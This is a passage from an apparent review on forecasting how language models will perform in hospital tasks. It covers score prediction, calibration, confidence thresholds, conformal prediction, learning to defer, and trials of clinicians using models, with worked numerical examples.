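Rating questions requires a sample of them, but Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, studied whether a language model could predict a score from a description of the task alone. Their collection, EVALCAST, contains 2,290 results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o from published papers, all converted to a scale from 0 to 100. For each result, they had a language model describe the task, the data and how the original researchers had questioned the model, leaving out the dataset's name and all results. Other models then had to predict the score.

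On results from 2025, GPT-5's predictions missed by 14.8 points on average, compared with 23.0 for predicting the mean score every time. That error is still too large for most comparisons with experts. Suppose GPT-5 predicts that a model will score 80 on a task where physicians are known to score 75. If the errors follow a bell curve, an average miss of 14.8 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 18.5, so the model has only a 61% chance of beating the physicians.

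GPT-5 might have seen some of the results during its training. Park and colleagues checked this by asking for predictions on 79 results from newly released papers, before search engines had indexed them. With web search, GPT-5 missed by 14.1 points, compared with 25.5 for guessing the mean, so memory doesn't explain its success. In an earlier trial, its search tool had found about 70% of the source papers, so anyone repeating the test would need to block them.

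GPT-5 was better at predicting which of two tasks would have the higher score than at predicting the scores themselves. Park and colleagues compared subsets of the same dataset, such as different subjects or levels of difficulty, with everything else held constant. GPT-5 ordered pairs correctly much more often than chance, especially when the true scores were far apart. Ranking is easier partly because shared errors cancel. If GPT-5 predicts 70 and 60 for two subsets whose true scores are 55 and 45, both predictions are 15 points too high, but the order is still right. A hospital with ten possible uses for a model could therefore use such predictions to decide which to test first.

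The ranking advantage varies a lot between predictors. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, missed scores by only about 5 points more than GPT-5 did, but the share of pairs it ordered correctly was nearly 20 percentage points lower.

Park and colleagues found recognisable causes for most of the 100 worst predictions of accuracy scores. In 34, the predicted score was too close to what random guessing would give. In 32, the prediction made too little allowance for errors building up over several steps, as they do in the ten additions. Another 22 relied on a model's general strength, which did not carry over to the task. A forecaster can check a prediction for these mistakes, for example by estimating the chance of success at each step and multiplying the results.

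The descriptions came from finished papers, which may have made prediction easier than it would be in practice. A hospital planning a new use may not yet know exactly what the questions will look like or how it will grade the answers. All the scores came from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so nobody knows whether GPT-5 would predict a newer model's scores as accurately.

### What people expect a model to do

Many decisions about where to use a model rest on someone's impression of it. Park and colleagues ran a pilot study in which seven doctoral students in language processing and machine learning each predicted 20 accuracy scores from the same descriptions. Their predictions were off by an average of 19.6 points, only slightly better than the 21.7 from predicting the mean. GPT-5 did better on the same 140 predictions. Seven people are too few for a general comparison, but the result suggests that technical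 training isn't enough to predict scores well.

Zhou and colleagues also cite a forecasting challenge by the researcher Nicholas Carlini in which people did only slightly better than chance at predicting GPT-4's performance.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people form such expectations. They collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people change their view of where else a model will succeed after seeing it get something right or wrong. People did this consistently enough that software could predict their conclusions. However, the models' successes follow a different pattern. When someone answers a hard question about chemistry, we reasonably assume that they can answer an easy one, but the same inference can fail for a language model.

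As a result, a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to give it. Vafa and colleagues found this especially where mistakes are costly. An invented example shows how it can happen. Out of 100 questions, a weaker model can answer 70 and a stronger one 85. People have seen the weaker model fail, so they use it for only 40 questions, and it gets 38 right and 2 wrong. They trust the stronger one with 90, and it gets 78 right and 12 wrong. If a right answer is worth 1 and a mistake costs *k*, the totals are

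weaker model: 38 − 2*k*

stronger model: 78 − 12*k*

The stronger model is the better choice only when *k* is below 4. When *k* is 10, meaning a mistake subtracts 10 times what a right answer adds, the weaker model's total is 18 and the stronger model's is −42. The stronger model is more capable, but people are worse at judging when to rely on it.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 paper by some of the ADeLe researchers, found that people's predictions became less reliable as models became more capable. The researchers also stress that a model can solve very hard college-level mathematics problems and still fail at basic arithmetic. If so, people can't avoid a model's errors just by keeping to tasks that look easy.

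Newer results are more encouraging about easy tasks, at least when a forecaster measures difficulty carefully. In the ADeLe tests, success generally fell as demands rose, and the models that often failed undemanding questions were mainly early ones. On familiar tasks, the assessor for o1 predicted at least a 90% chance of success on 8,926 of the 16,108 questions, and these probabilities were close to the actual success rates. So o1 was dependable on a large share of the questions, but identifying them required ratings on 18 scales. Someone judging difficulty without those ratings might overlook that a question is long or unusual.

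Reading a model's answer may not correct a wrong impression. The supplement also describes work by Steyvers and colleagues, who found that people could not reliably tell from a model's explanation whether a statement was correct. Longer explanations made them more confident whether or not the answer was right.

### Capability profiles for workplace tasks

People usually know what their own work requires, even if they don't know what a model can do. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) build on this in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They used a version of the ADeLe method to profile six AI systems on about 19,500 rated questions, and surveyed 410 employees in six fields of work, from warehouses to programming. Each employee chose their five most important activities, imagined building a robot helper for each one, and divided 100 points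 among the five capabilities that helper would need most.

The researchers combine the two by averaging a system's capabilities, using the employees' points as weights. The average is again a geometric mean, so a serious weakness in an important capability lowers the score a lot. Suppose a system's capability is 20 in language and 5 in keeping track of objects. For an activity that is 80% language and 20% objects, its suitability is

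20^0.8 × 5^0.2 ≈ 15.2

and with the weights reversed it is about 6.6. The system suits the first activity better, but neither number is a probability of success.

The scores can't be converted into probabilities of success, because the employees rated how much each capability matters to an activity, not how much of it the activity needs. Checking a label for spelling mistakes and interpreting a complicated contract could both be rated 80% language. The system would then get the same score for both, although interpreting the contract is far harder. Prunty and colleagues considered having employees rate the demand level of individual pieces of work, which would solve this problem, but judged it impractical for a whole organisation. They recommend using the scores to choose what to pilot.

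Capabilities were also hard to separate in their data. They began with 18 and dropped two because the two language models that rated the questions disagreed about them. They merged the remaining 16 into eight because questions that demanded a lot of one capability usually demanded a lot of others. If every question that needs planning also needs memory, a model's failures can't show which of the two it lacks. It would then be hard to predict whether the model will succeed at a new task that needs only planning.

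The six systems' strengths and weaknesses varied more by capability than by model family, and the employees' activities required largely the same core capabilities. These findings suggest that such profiles will be more useful for identifying broad weaknesses than for choosing between similar systems or similar office tasks.

### Limits on predicting an agent from its behaviour

All these methods predict a model's behaviour in new conditions from its past behaviour or from results on similar tasks. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that even complete records of past behaviour may not be enough to predict what an agent will do in new conditions. They assume that the agent always chooses the action with the best expected result according to its internal model of the world, and that this internal model is exactly right about the setting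 where people have observed the agent.

The paper's example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. It has learned precisely how well each treatment works on its usual patients. A hospital now wants to use it for patients who take another drug that brings everyone's blood pressure to a good level. The table shows how often each treatment succeeds under two internal models the AI might have.

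| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual patients, both internal models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the other drug, one internal model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the other drug, the alternative internal model | 80% | 40% |

Both internal models fit every observation of the usual patients. The AI would choose B for the new patients with one model and A with the other, so no further observation of the usual patients could show which it will choose.

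Past behaviour does narrow the possibilities. In the example, 40% of the usual patients have good blood pressure without the other drug. A works for half of them and B for all of them, or 20% and 40% of all patients. For the remaining 60%, the AI's internal model could imply any success rate, so the expected success rate for the new patients could be anywhere from 20% to 80% for A and from 40% to 100% for B. These ranges overlap, so neither choice can be ruled out.

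If 80% of the usual patients had good blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the ranges would be 40% to 60% for A and 80% to 100% for B, so the AI would certainly choose B. Behaviour is easier to predict when the new condition was already common in the cases people observed.

Real language models may choose inconsistently and may represent even familiar settings incorrectly, so their past behaviour may reveal less than it does in this example. Forecasters get around the limit by making assumptions, as they must when they estimate accuracy from unlabelled records. ADeLe's assessors assume that a model will do about equally well on questions with the same ratings. This assumption can fail when the new setting differs in a way that no scale measures, such as when a patient deliberately gives misleading answers. The most direct remedy is to test the model on some cases with the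 new condition.

### The missing measure of the experts

The margin between a model and human experts also depends on the experts' score, so even a perfect prediction of the model's score isn't enough to predict it. In the two invented questions from earlier, the model had a 73% chance of getting the rare drug interaction right and a 47% chance of getting the difficult calculation right. Suppose pharmacists get 90% of questions like the first right and 30% of questions like the second. The model is then 17 points behind them on the drug interaction and 17 points ahead on the calculation. A hospital that assigned work by the model's ability levels alone would therefore give it the questions that pharmacists answer better.

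None of this research measures experts on the same scales. ADeLe's levels are tied to the general population by a rule of thumb that nobody has checked against real test results. About one person in 1,000 could answer a medical question at level 4, but the same question may be routine for a specialist. EVALCAST predicts only the scores of AI models. Prunty and colleagues see profiles of human workers as a future extension, and note that any one person can answer only a limited number of questions.

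A hospital could get around that limit by pooling its pharmacists' answers. If 20 pharmacists each answered 50 rated questions, the hospital would have 1,000 answers, enough to draw a rough curve of the group's success on each of the most important scales. It could then predict the pharmacists' score on a new task in the same way as the model's. The pharmacists would have to work with their usual references, and the prediction would still leave out anything they learn from seeing the patient.

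This effort is hard to justify for a single task. If the pharmacists are going to answer questions anyway, the hospital can give them and the model the same questions from the task itself and measure the margin directly. Profiling the experts becomes worthwhile when the hospital has many tasks to consider or expects to change models often. The experts' abilities change slowly, so the hospital could keep their profile for years and measure only each new model.

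## Deciding which individual cases to trust to the model

In the last example, the model and the pharmacists each did better on a different kind of question. A model that is worse than experts overall can still be better on some cases. If a hospital can identify those cases beforehand, it can give them to the model and the rest to the experts. The forecaster then has to estimate how much better this split would do than the experts alone.

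*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated such a split on German mammograms. The model scored each exam for the likelihood of cancer and decided only the exams with very low or very high scores. The radiologist's original decision stood for the rest. The table shows the results at two screening sites that had supplied no training data.

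| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Split | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The model alone did worse than the average radiologist on both measures, but the split did better on both. It also correctly cleared 63% of the exams without a radiologist. However, the original screening had found every cancer in the test, so the study can't show what happens to cancers that both original readers missed. The simulation also assumes that radiologists would accept all of the model's confident decisions. Vara, a company that develops screening software, funded the study and employed some of the researchers.

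### Calibration and ranking

Deciding which cases to trust to the model requires a confidence score that is higher when the model is right than when it is wrong. Good calibration alone does not provide one. For example, a model that gets 80 of 100 questions right and reports 80% confidence in every answer is well calibrated, but its scores can't be used to separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

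- Model A gives every answer a confidence of 80%. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone find the 20 wrong answers. The AUROC, here the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, is 0.5.
- Model B gives its 80 right answers a confidence of 99% and its 20 wrong answers 98%. It is badly overconfident, but its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 98.5% separates the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly.

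Past cases can fix model B's calibration by showing that 98% really means "wrong", but nothing similar can help model A. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Answer or Defer?* that recalibrating without reordering the cases doesn't change how many a threshold can accept at a given error rate.

Models with similar Brier scores can differ in calibration. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark* compared Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 on diseases of the mouth. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 25 points for Claude and 8 for Gemini, but their Brier scores were almost the same (0.104 and 0.109). The Brier score also depends on accuracy and on how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, so Claude must have done better on one or both of these.

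### Abstaining below a confidence threshold

The simplest rule accepts the model's answer if its confidence reaches a threshold and sends the case to an expert otherwise. A hospital can set the threshold in four steps:

1. Collect cases with known answers that the model did not train on, and record its answer and confidence for each.
2. For every possible threshold, calculate the coverage (the share of cases the model would keep) and the error rate among those cases.
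3. Choose the threshold with the highest coverage among those with an acceptable error rate.
4. Test that threshold on fresh cases, since it may have looked good partly by chance.

Suppose a hospital does this with 1,000 cases that an expert has also read.

| Model's confidence | Cases | Model right | Expert right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 500 | 490 | 465 |
| 80% to 95% | 300 | 255 | 261 |
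| Below 80% | 200 | 105 | 154 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 850 | 880 |

If the model answers every case, its error rate is 15%. With a threshold of 80%, it answers 80% of cases and its error rate falls to 6.9%. With a threshold of 95%, it answers 50% of cases and its error rate falls to 2%.

The most accurate of these splits gives the model its 500 most confident cases and the expert the rest. Together they get 490 + 261 + 154 = 905 right, compared with 850 for the model alone and 880 for the expert alone. Lowering the threshold to 80% reduces the number right to 899, but the expert reads 200 cases instead of 500. This saves 300 readings and adds 6 errors, so it is worthwhile if avoiding an error is worth less than 50 readings.

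The gain could disappear at another hospital. If the model were right on only 460 of its 500 most confident cases there, and nothing else changed, splitting the cases would produce 875 correct answers, fewer than the expert alone. A forecaster should therefore estimate how much accuracy the model will lose at the new hospital on the cases it keeps, which may differ from the loss across all cases.

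Leibig and colleagues tried several pairs of thresholds. With the pair that automated the most exams, the model correctly cleared 74% of exams at the two new sites, and the split had a sensitivity of 86.8% and a specificity of 95.9%. With the most cautious pair, the model cleared 45%, sensitivity rose to 93.3%, and specificity fell to 91.0%, which means 90 false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women instead of 41.

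A later study of more than 41,000 Dutch mammograms also had a model decide only when it was confident. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025) reports that cancer detection and recall rates stayed about the same. In a Radiological Society of North America press release, the lead researcher said "We're not there yet" about sending women home without a radiologist seeing their mammogram.

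Forecasters also have to state how they count abstentions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. But a model that always abstains never makes an error, so an error rate means little without the coverage, which is the share of cases the model answers.

### Conformal prediction

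Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that a simple threshold lacks. Instead of one answer, it gives a list of possible answers, long enough to include the right one at a rate chosen in advance. For a rate of 90%, the steps are:

1. Take 99 cases with known diagnoses that the model did not train on, and note the probability it gave to the correct diagnosis in each.
2. Sort these probabilities from highest to lowest and find the 90th. Suppose it is 15%.
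3. For each new patient, list every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives a patient an 80% probability of pneumonia, 12% of heart failure and 8% of a blood clot, its list of diagnoses contains only pneumonia. If the probabilities are 45%, 35% and 20%, the list contains all three. A hospital could accept the model's diagnosis when the list contains only one and send the other patients to a doctor.

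The guarantee comes from ranking the probabilities that the model assigns to the correct diagnoses. If the new patient comes from the same source as the 99 earlier ones, the new patient's probability is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the top 90, and in that case it is at least 15%. The guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated, though a poor model will produce longer lists.

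The lists include the correct diagnosis for 90% of all patients, but the rate can be lower among patients who get a single diagnosis. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 patients get a list of all three possible diagnoses and 400 get a single diagnosis. The full lists always include the correct diagnosis, so all 100 expected errors could fall among the 400 single diagnoses, an error rate of 25%. A hospital that plans to act on single diagnoses has to measure their error rate separately.

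Statisticians call the assumption behind the guarantee exchangeability, meaning that the old and new cases could have come in any order. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If a new scanner makes the model assign the correct diagnosis a probability below 15% in a quarter of cases, the lists will include the right answer only 75% of the time, and nothing in them would reveal the problem. Repeating the first two steps with local cases restores the guarantee until conditions change again. Pan and colleagues note that the assumption also fails when cases arriving over time depend on one another, as might happen during an outbreak.

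### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold passes cases to the expert based only on the model's confidence, regardless of how well the expert will do on them. Learning to defer uses past decisions by both the model and the expert to predict which is more likely to be right on each case.

In the example with 1,000 cases, suppose that half of the 300 cases in the middle group have earlier scans, which only the expert can see. Among those 150, the expert gets 141 right and the model 126. Among the 150 without earlier scans, the expert gets 120 right and the model 129. Giving the expert only the middle cases with earlier scans produces

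490 + 141 + 129 + 154 = 914

correct answers. That is 9 more than the best split by confidence alone, and the expert reads 350 cases instead of 500.

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier that predicts the answer and a rejector that decides whether to use the classifier or the expert. Using the expert's decisions in training lets the classifier concentrate on cases where the expert is weak. HealthITAnalytics' *Machine Learning Tool Knows when to Defer to Human Clinicians* reports that their system did 8% better than either the model or the expert alone at detecting enlarged hearts on X-rays. However, the experts in that test were simulated.

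In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) present CoDoC, a method that needs only scores from the finished model, so it also works with a model that a hospital has bought and can't retrain. Its users collect past cases with the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. For each score, CoDoC estimates whether the model or the clinician does better, and it defers to the clinician where the clinician does better. There may be few sick patients at any one score (the training set for British mammograms had only 243 cancers among 12,169 cases), so CoDoC smooths its estimates across nearby scores.

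At one setting, CoDoC had a sensitivity of 64.4% on new British mammograms, close to the first radiologist's 62.7% and the 64.9% of the model alone. Its specificity was 96.5%, higher than the radiologist's 92.8% and the model's 93.9%. The sensitivities are lower than in the German study partly because the British test also counted cancers that doctors found up to 39 months later.

Splitting cases between a model and experts does not always help. Dvijotham and colleagues also tried CoDoC with five commercial systems that check chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. It improved specificity for three of them. For the other two, the researchers showed that no rule based on the confidence score could have produced a significant improvement.

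With several experts to choose from, the rule can also weigh the cost of their time. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) suggests a cost for each expert that, averaged over similar cases, comes to

**expected cost = cost of an error × chance of an error + cost of the expert's time**

Suppose an error costs $100, a generalist's time costs $2 per case, a specialist's time costs $8, and running the model costs nothing. If the chance of an error on a case is 15% for the model, 8% for the generalist and 4% for the specialist, the expected costs are $15, $10 and $12, so the generalist should take it. If the chances are 40%, 20% and 6%, the expected costs are $40, $22 and $14, so the specialist should take it.

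These chances have to come from each expert's record on similar cases. A new doctor may have only a short record, and any doctor's record can go out of date as the doctor gains experience or the hospital changes its equipment.

### Tests of language models' stated confidence

The easiest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 medical exam questions and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. GPT-5 was the most accurate, with 91.1% of answers correct, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 6.3 points. Gemini 2.5 was almost as accurate, at 90.4%, but its gap was 9.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the smallest gap, 6.0 points, and got 88.6% of answers correct.

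These gaps measure calibration, but not how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) measured that ranking for nine older models. The models' stated confidence had AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.70. The probability that each model computed for the letter it chose did much better, with AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.87.

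GPT-4o got 89% of the questions right. With a threshold on this probability, about 72% of its answers would have been kept, and 98% of those were correct, compared with 66% of the answers below the threshold. The researchers chose the threshold using the same questions, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones. The method suits multiple-choice questions better than long answers, and some companies don't provide the probabilities.

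Stated confidence has been even less useful on medical images. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, a study of heart tracings, Gemini's average confidence was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) found that Google's MedGemma gave the same confidence to 96% of its images of bowel tissue. Its confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance.

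Sabbaghziarani and colleagues asked eight open-weight models whether brain scans showed a tumour or other abnormality. On 1,206 images from patients treated for brain tumours, no confidence threshold kept the error rate among accepted answers to 5% for any model, even when the researchers picked the threshold after seeing the correct answers. At an error rate of 10%, Gemma-4-12B's answers could be accepted for 24% of the images, and those of each other model for at most 2.5%.

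The main reason was that confidence depended more on which answer a model gave than on whether it was right. Gemma's average confidence was 97% for a "yes", right or wrong, and about 91% for a "no", so a high confidence threshold mostly selected its "yes" answers. Among these patients, 70% of the images showed an abnormality, and 17% of the "yes" answers were wrong. If only 10% of the images had shown one, 81% of the "yes" answers would have been wrong at the same sensitivity and specificity. A threshold that works in a cancer clinic could therefore fail badly in general screening.

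*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent attempted 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, five times each, and rated its confidence after finishing. Calibration was noticeably better in the newer models. Newer models were also generally better at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures on the customer service tasks, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at this than older ones.

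That improvement is uncertain because it is based on only 26 customer service tasks. Errors in the answer key can also make a model look overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 other customer service tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them, and calibration looked better without those tasks.

Training can improve a model's stated confidence. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) describes a training method for models that answer questions about medical images. A model trained this way made fewer wrong recommendations because it abstained when uncertain. Instead of relying on stated confidence, a hospital can also train an assessor on the model's past successes and failures.

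### Confident errors

A confidence threshold can't stop errors that the model makes with high confidence. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) counted wrong answers with a stated confidence above 80% on 500 medical exam questions. GPT-5 looked safe by this measure, with confident errors making up only 3.4% of its answers. It got 83% of the questions right, and its average confidence was 81%.

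The researchers then replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The table shows how two of the models responded.

| | Chose "insufficient information" | Average confidence | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19% | 69% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 86% | 43% |

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o but made fewer than half as many confident errors, because its confidence fell further. A hospital using a confidence threshold of 80% would therefore be safer with GPT-5, even though GPT-5 chose a wrong option more often.

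The test may exaggerate the problem, because the questions still contained enough information to work out the answer. "None of these" would have been a more accurate option than "insufficient information". *CLEAR* (2026) found that models' abstention rates depended strongly on how the option to abstain was worded, and that only 4 of 17 models reacted sensibly when researchers added "I don't know" to the possible answers.

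Tahermazandarani and colleagues also tried warning the models that details might be missing. With the strongest warning, GPT-5's average confidence fell by only about one point. The warnings did not remove any facts from the questions, so a large drop would not necessarily have been an improvement.

Since the model's confidence doesn't reveal these errors, a hospital has to look for them among the answers it accepts. If 2% of accepted answers are wrong, checking 100 at random gives an 87% chance of finding at least one error. Pan and colleagues also advise retesting the affected parts of a system after any change to the model, its instructions or its tools, because earlier results may no longer apply.

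### Failures hidden in subgroups

A model's confident errors may be concentrated in one group of patients, and a low average error rate can hide them. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have a common form of a disease and the other 100 have a rare form. The table shows a model's errors before and after the hospital sets a confidence threshold.

| | Errors with no threshold | Errors among accepted cases |
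|---|---|---|
| Common form | 90 of 900 (10%) | 12 of 600 (2%) |
| Rare form | 30 of 100 (30%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| All patients | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 32 of 650 (4.9%) |

The threshold cuts the overall error rate by more than half, but it raises the error rate among accepted patients with the rare form from 30% to 40%, because the model is confident when it mistakes the rare form for something else.

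Small tumours may be a real example. The models that Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tested found between 3% and 46% of the smallest abnormalities, and most did much better on large ones. But their average confidence hardly changed with size. For one model, Qwen3.6-27B, sensitivity nearly doubled from the smallest group to the largest, while confidence rose only from 95% to 96%.

Calibration can vary by medical specialty too. In Boie and colleagues' study, the six models' average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.1 points for questions about skin and 14.1 for social and preventive medicine. Each specialty had only 100 questions, so part of this difference could be chance.

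Splitting cases between a model and experts can protect some groups better than using the model alone. In Leibig and colleagues' study, the model alone found significantly fewer cancers than radiologists in several subgroups, while the split did not do significantly worse than radiologists in any. That is reassuring for the larger subgroups, but in a small one even a serious loss might not be statistically significant.

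As with rare diseases, a random sample may include too few patients from a small subgroup, so a hospital should usually sample that subgroup directly. It should also choose the subgroups before looking at the results. If it tests 20 subgroups at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect about one false alarm even if the model works equally well for all of them.

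## Predicting results when clinicians use the model

A hospital can split its cases between the model and experts, but more commonly a clinician sees the model's output and then makes the final decision. The result can be better or worse than the clinician or the model would achieve alone, so a forecaster can't infer it from the model's score. Patients benefit only if the advice changes their care in time.

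### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

Let *m* be the share of cases in which the model is right. Clinicians accept most of its right answers but override some, so let *a* be the share of those cases that still end with the right answer. Let *r* be the share of the model's wrong answers that clinicians replace with the right one. Then

**joint accuracy = *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *r***

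A more accurate model raises *m*, but it can also lower *r*. Clinicians may stop checking a model that is nearly always right, and its remaining mistakes may be the most convincing ones. The table compares an old model and its replacement on 1,000 invented cases.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 800 | 900 |
| Clinicians keep the right answer | 760 (95%) | 873 (97%) |
| Model wrong | 200 | 100 |
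| Clinicians correct the mistake | 140 (70%) | 10 (10%) |
| Final answer right | 900 | 883 |

The new model makes half as many mistakes as the old one, yet clinicians get 17 more cases wrong when they use it. To match their result with the old model, they would have to correct 27 of the new model's 100 mistakes instead of 10. The new model alone would get 900 cases right, which is more than clinicians get right when they use it.

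Training doesn't reliably prevent clinicians from accepting wrong advice. NEJM Clinician reports a trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. For one group, researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into its suggestions. About 70% of the physicians consulted it, and those who received the flawed suggestions had significantly lower diagnostic scores. The trial shows that *r* can be low among trained physicians, but researchers wrote the errors, and a forecaster needs to know how often clinicians catch the errors a model makes by itself.

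### What happened in hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare different kinds of score, the paper used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

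On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). They also did worse than the better of the two on decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), but did better on creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image (*g* = 0.19). The gain on creation tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks mix parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI does well. By these definitions, choosing between possible diagnoses is a decision task and drafting a discharge summary is a creation task.

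Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments illustrates this with AI systems that were equally accurate on two tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
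| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Given these scores, people must have overridden at least 4 of every 73 correct suggestions on the hotel reviews, since their final score was below the AI's 73%. On the birds, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes in every 100 pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A forecaster who knew only that the AI was 73% accurate on both tasks could not have predicted the 21-point difference between the two results.

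Comparing the combination with the better of people alone and the AI alone is slightly too strict, because researchers choose the better one after seeing the scores. Suppose all three are truly 80% accurate, and chance typically moves each measured score by 2 points. The higher of the first two scores will average about 81%, so the combination will appear about a point worse on average. This effect is too small to explain the large losses where the AI was clearly better. Where the law requires a clinician to make the decision, the AI alone isn't an option, so the relevant comparison is with people alone.

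*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 26, 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The loss was estimated from only 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. The estimated gain may be somewhat too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can be a sign of publication bias.

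People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. Only three experiments in the 2024 review had tried this, too few to show an effect. The newer finding is still exploratory, because experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in many ways. The researchers also made many such comparisons without correcting for multiple testing.

In both reviews, more than 90% of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so an average is a weak predictor of the result at any one hospital. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined two studies that scored clinicians on diagnosis or treatment decisions. They found an average gain of 4.9 points from using a language model, with a 95% confidence interval for that average of 0.7 to 9.1. The prediction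 interval, which describes the likely result in a new setting, ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.

### Trials of physicians using language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a Stanford-led trial with 50 physicians in late 2023. Half could use GPT-4 and their normal references, and the other half had only the references. Each physician had an hour for up to six unpublished written cases based on real patients. Graders, who didn't know which group a physician was in, scored the final diagnosis, the alternatives, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

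The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The gap has at least two possible explanations. Physicians may have rejected good advice, or they may never have received it. The researchers refined their instructions to GPT-4 beforehand, whereas the physicians asked whatever they liked, and fewer than one in five used such models weekly. A chatbot's *m* therefore depends partly on the user, so a score that researchers get with a careful prompt can overstate the quality of the advice clinicians will see.

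A related trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, examined decisions about treatment and further tests. Ninety-two physicians worked on five cases in which new information appeared step by step. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and those without it 35.7%, a difference of 6.5 points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. Physicians using GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case and wrote longer answers, but the difference in scores was still 3.7 points after adjustment for length. The scoring did not penalise wrong answers, which could favour anyone who lists more options. However, reviewers rated similar shares of answers as potentially causing severe harm, 7.7% with GPT-4 and 7.5% without.

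In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) reused the 2024 diagnosis cases and scoring but changed how clinicians and GPT-4 worked together. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case itself, list where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the clinician's, and criticise each diagnosis. Some of the 70 clinicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the others gave theirs first.

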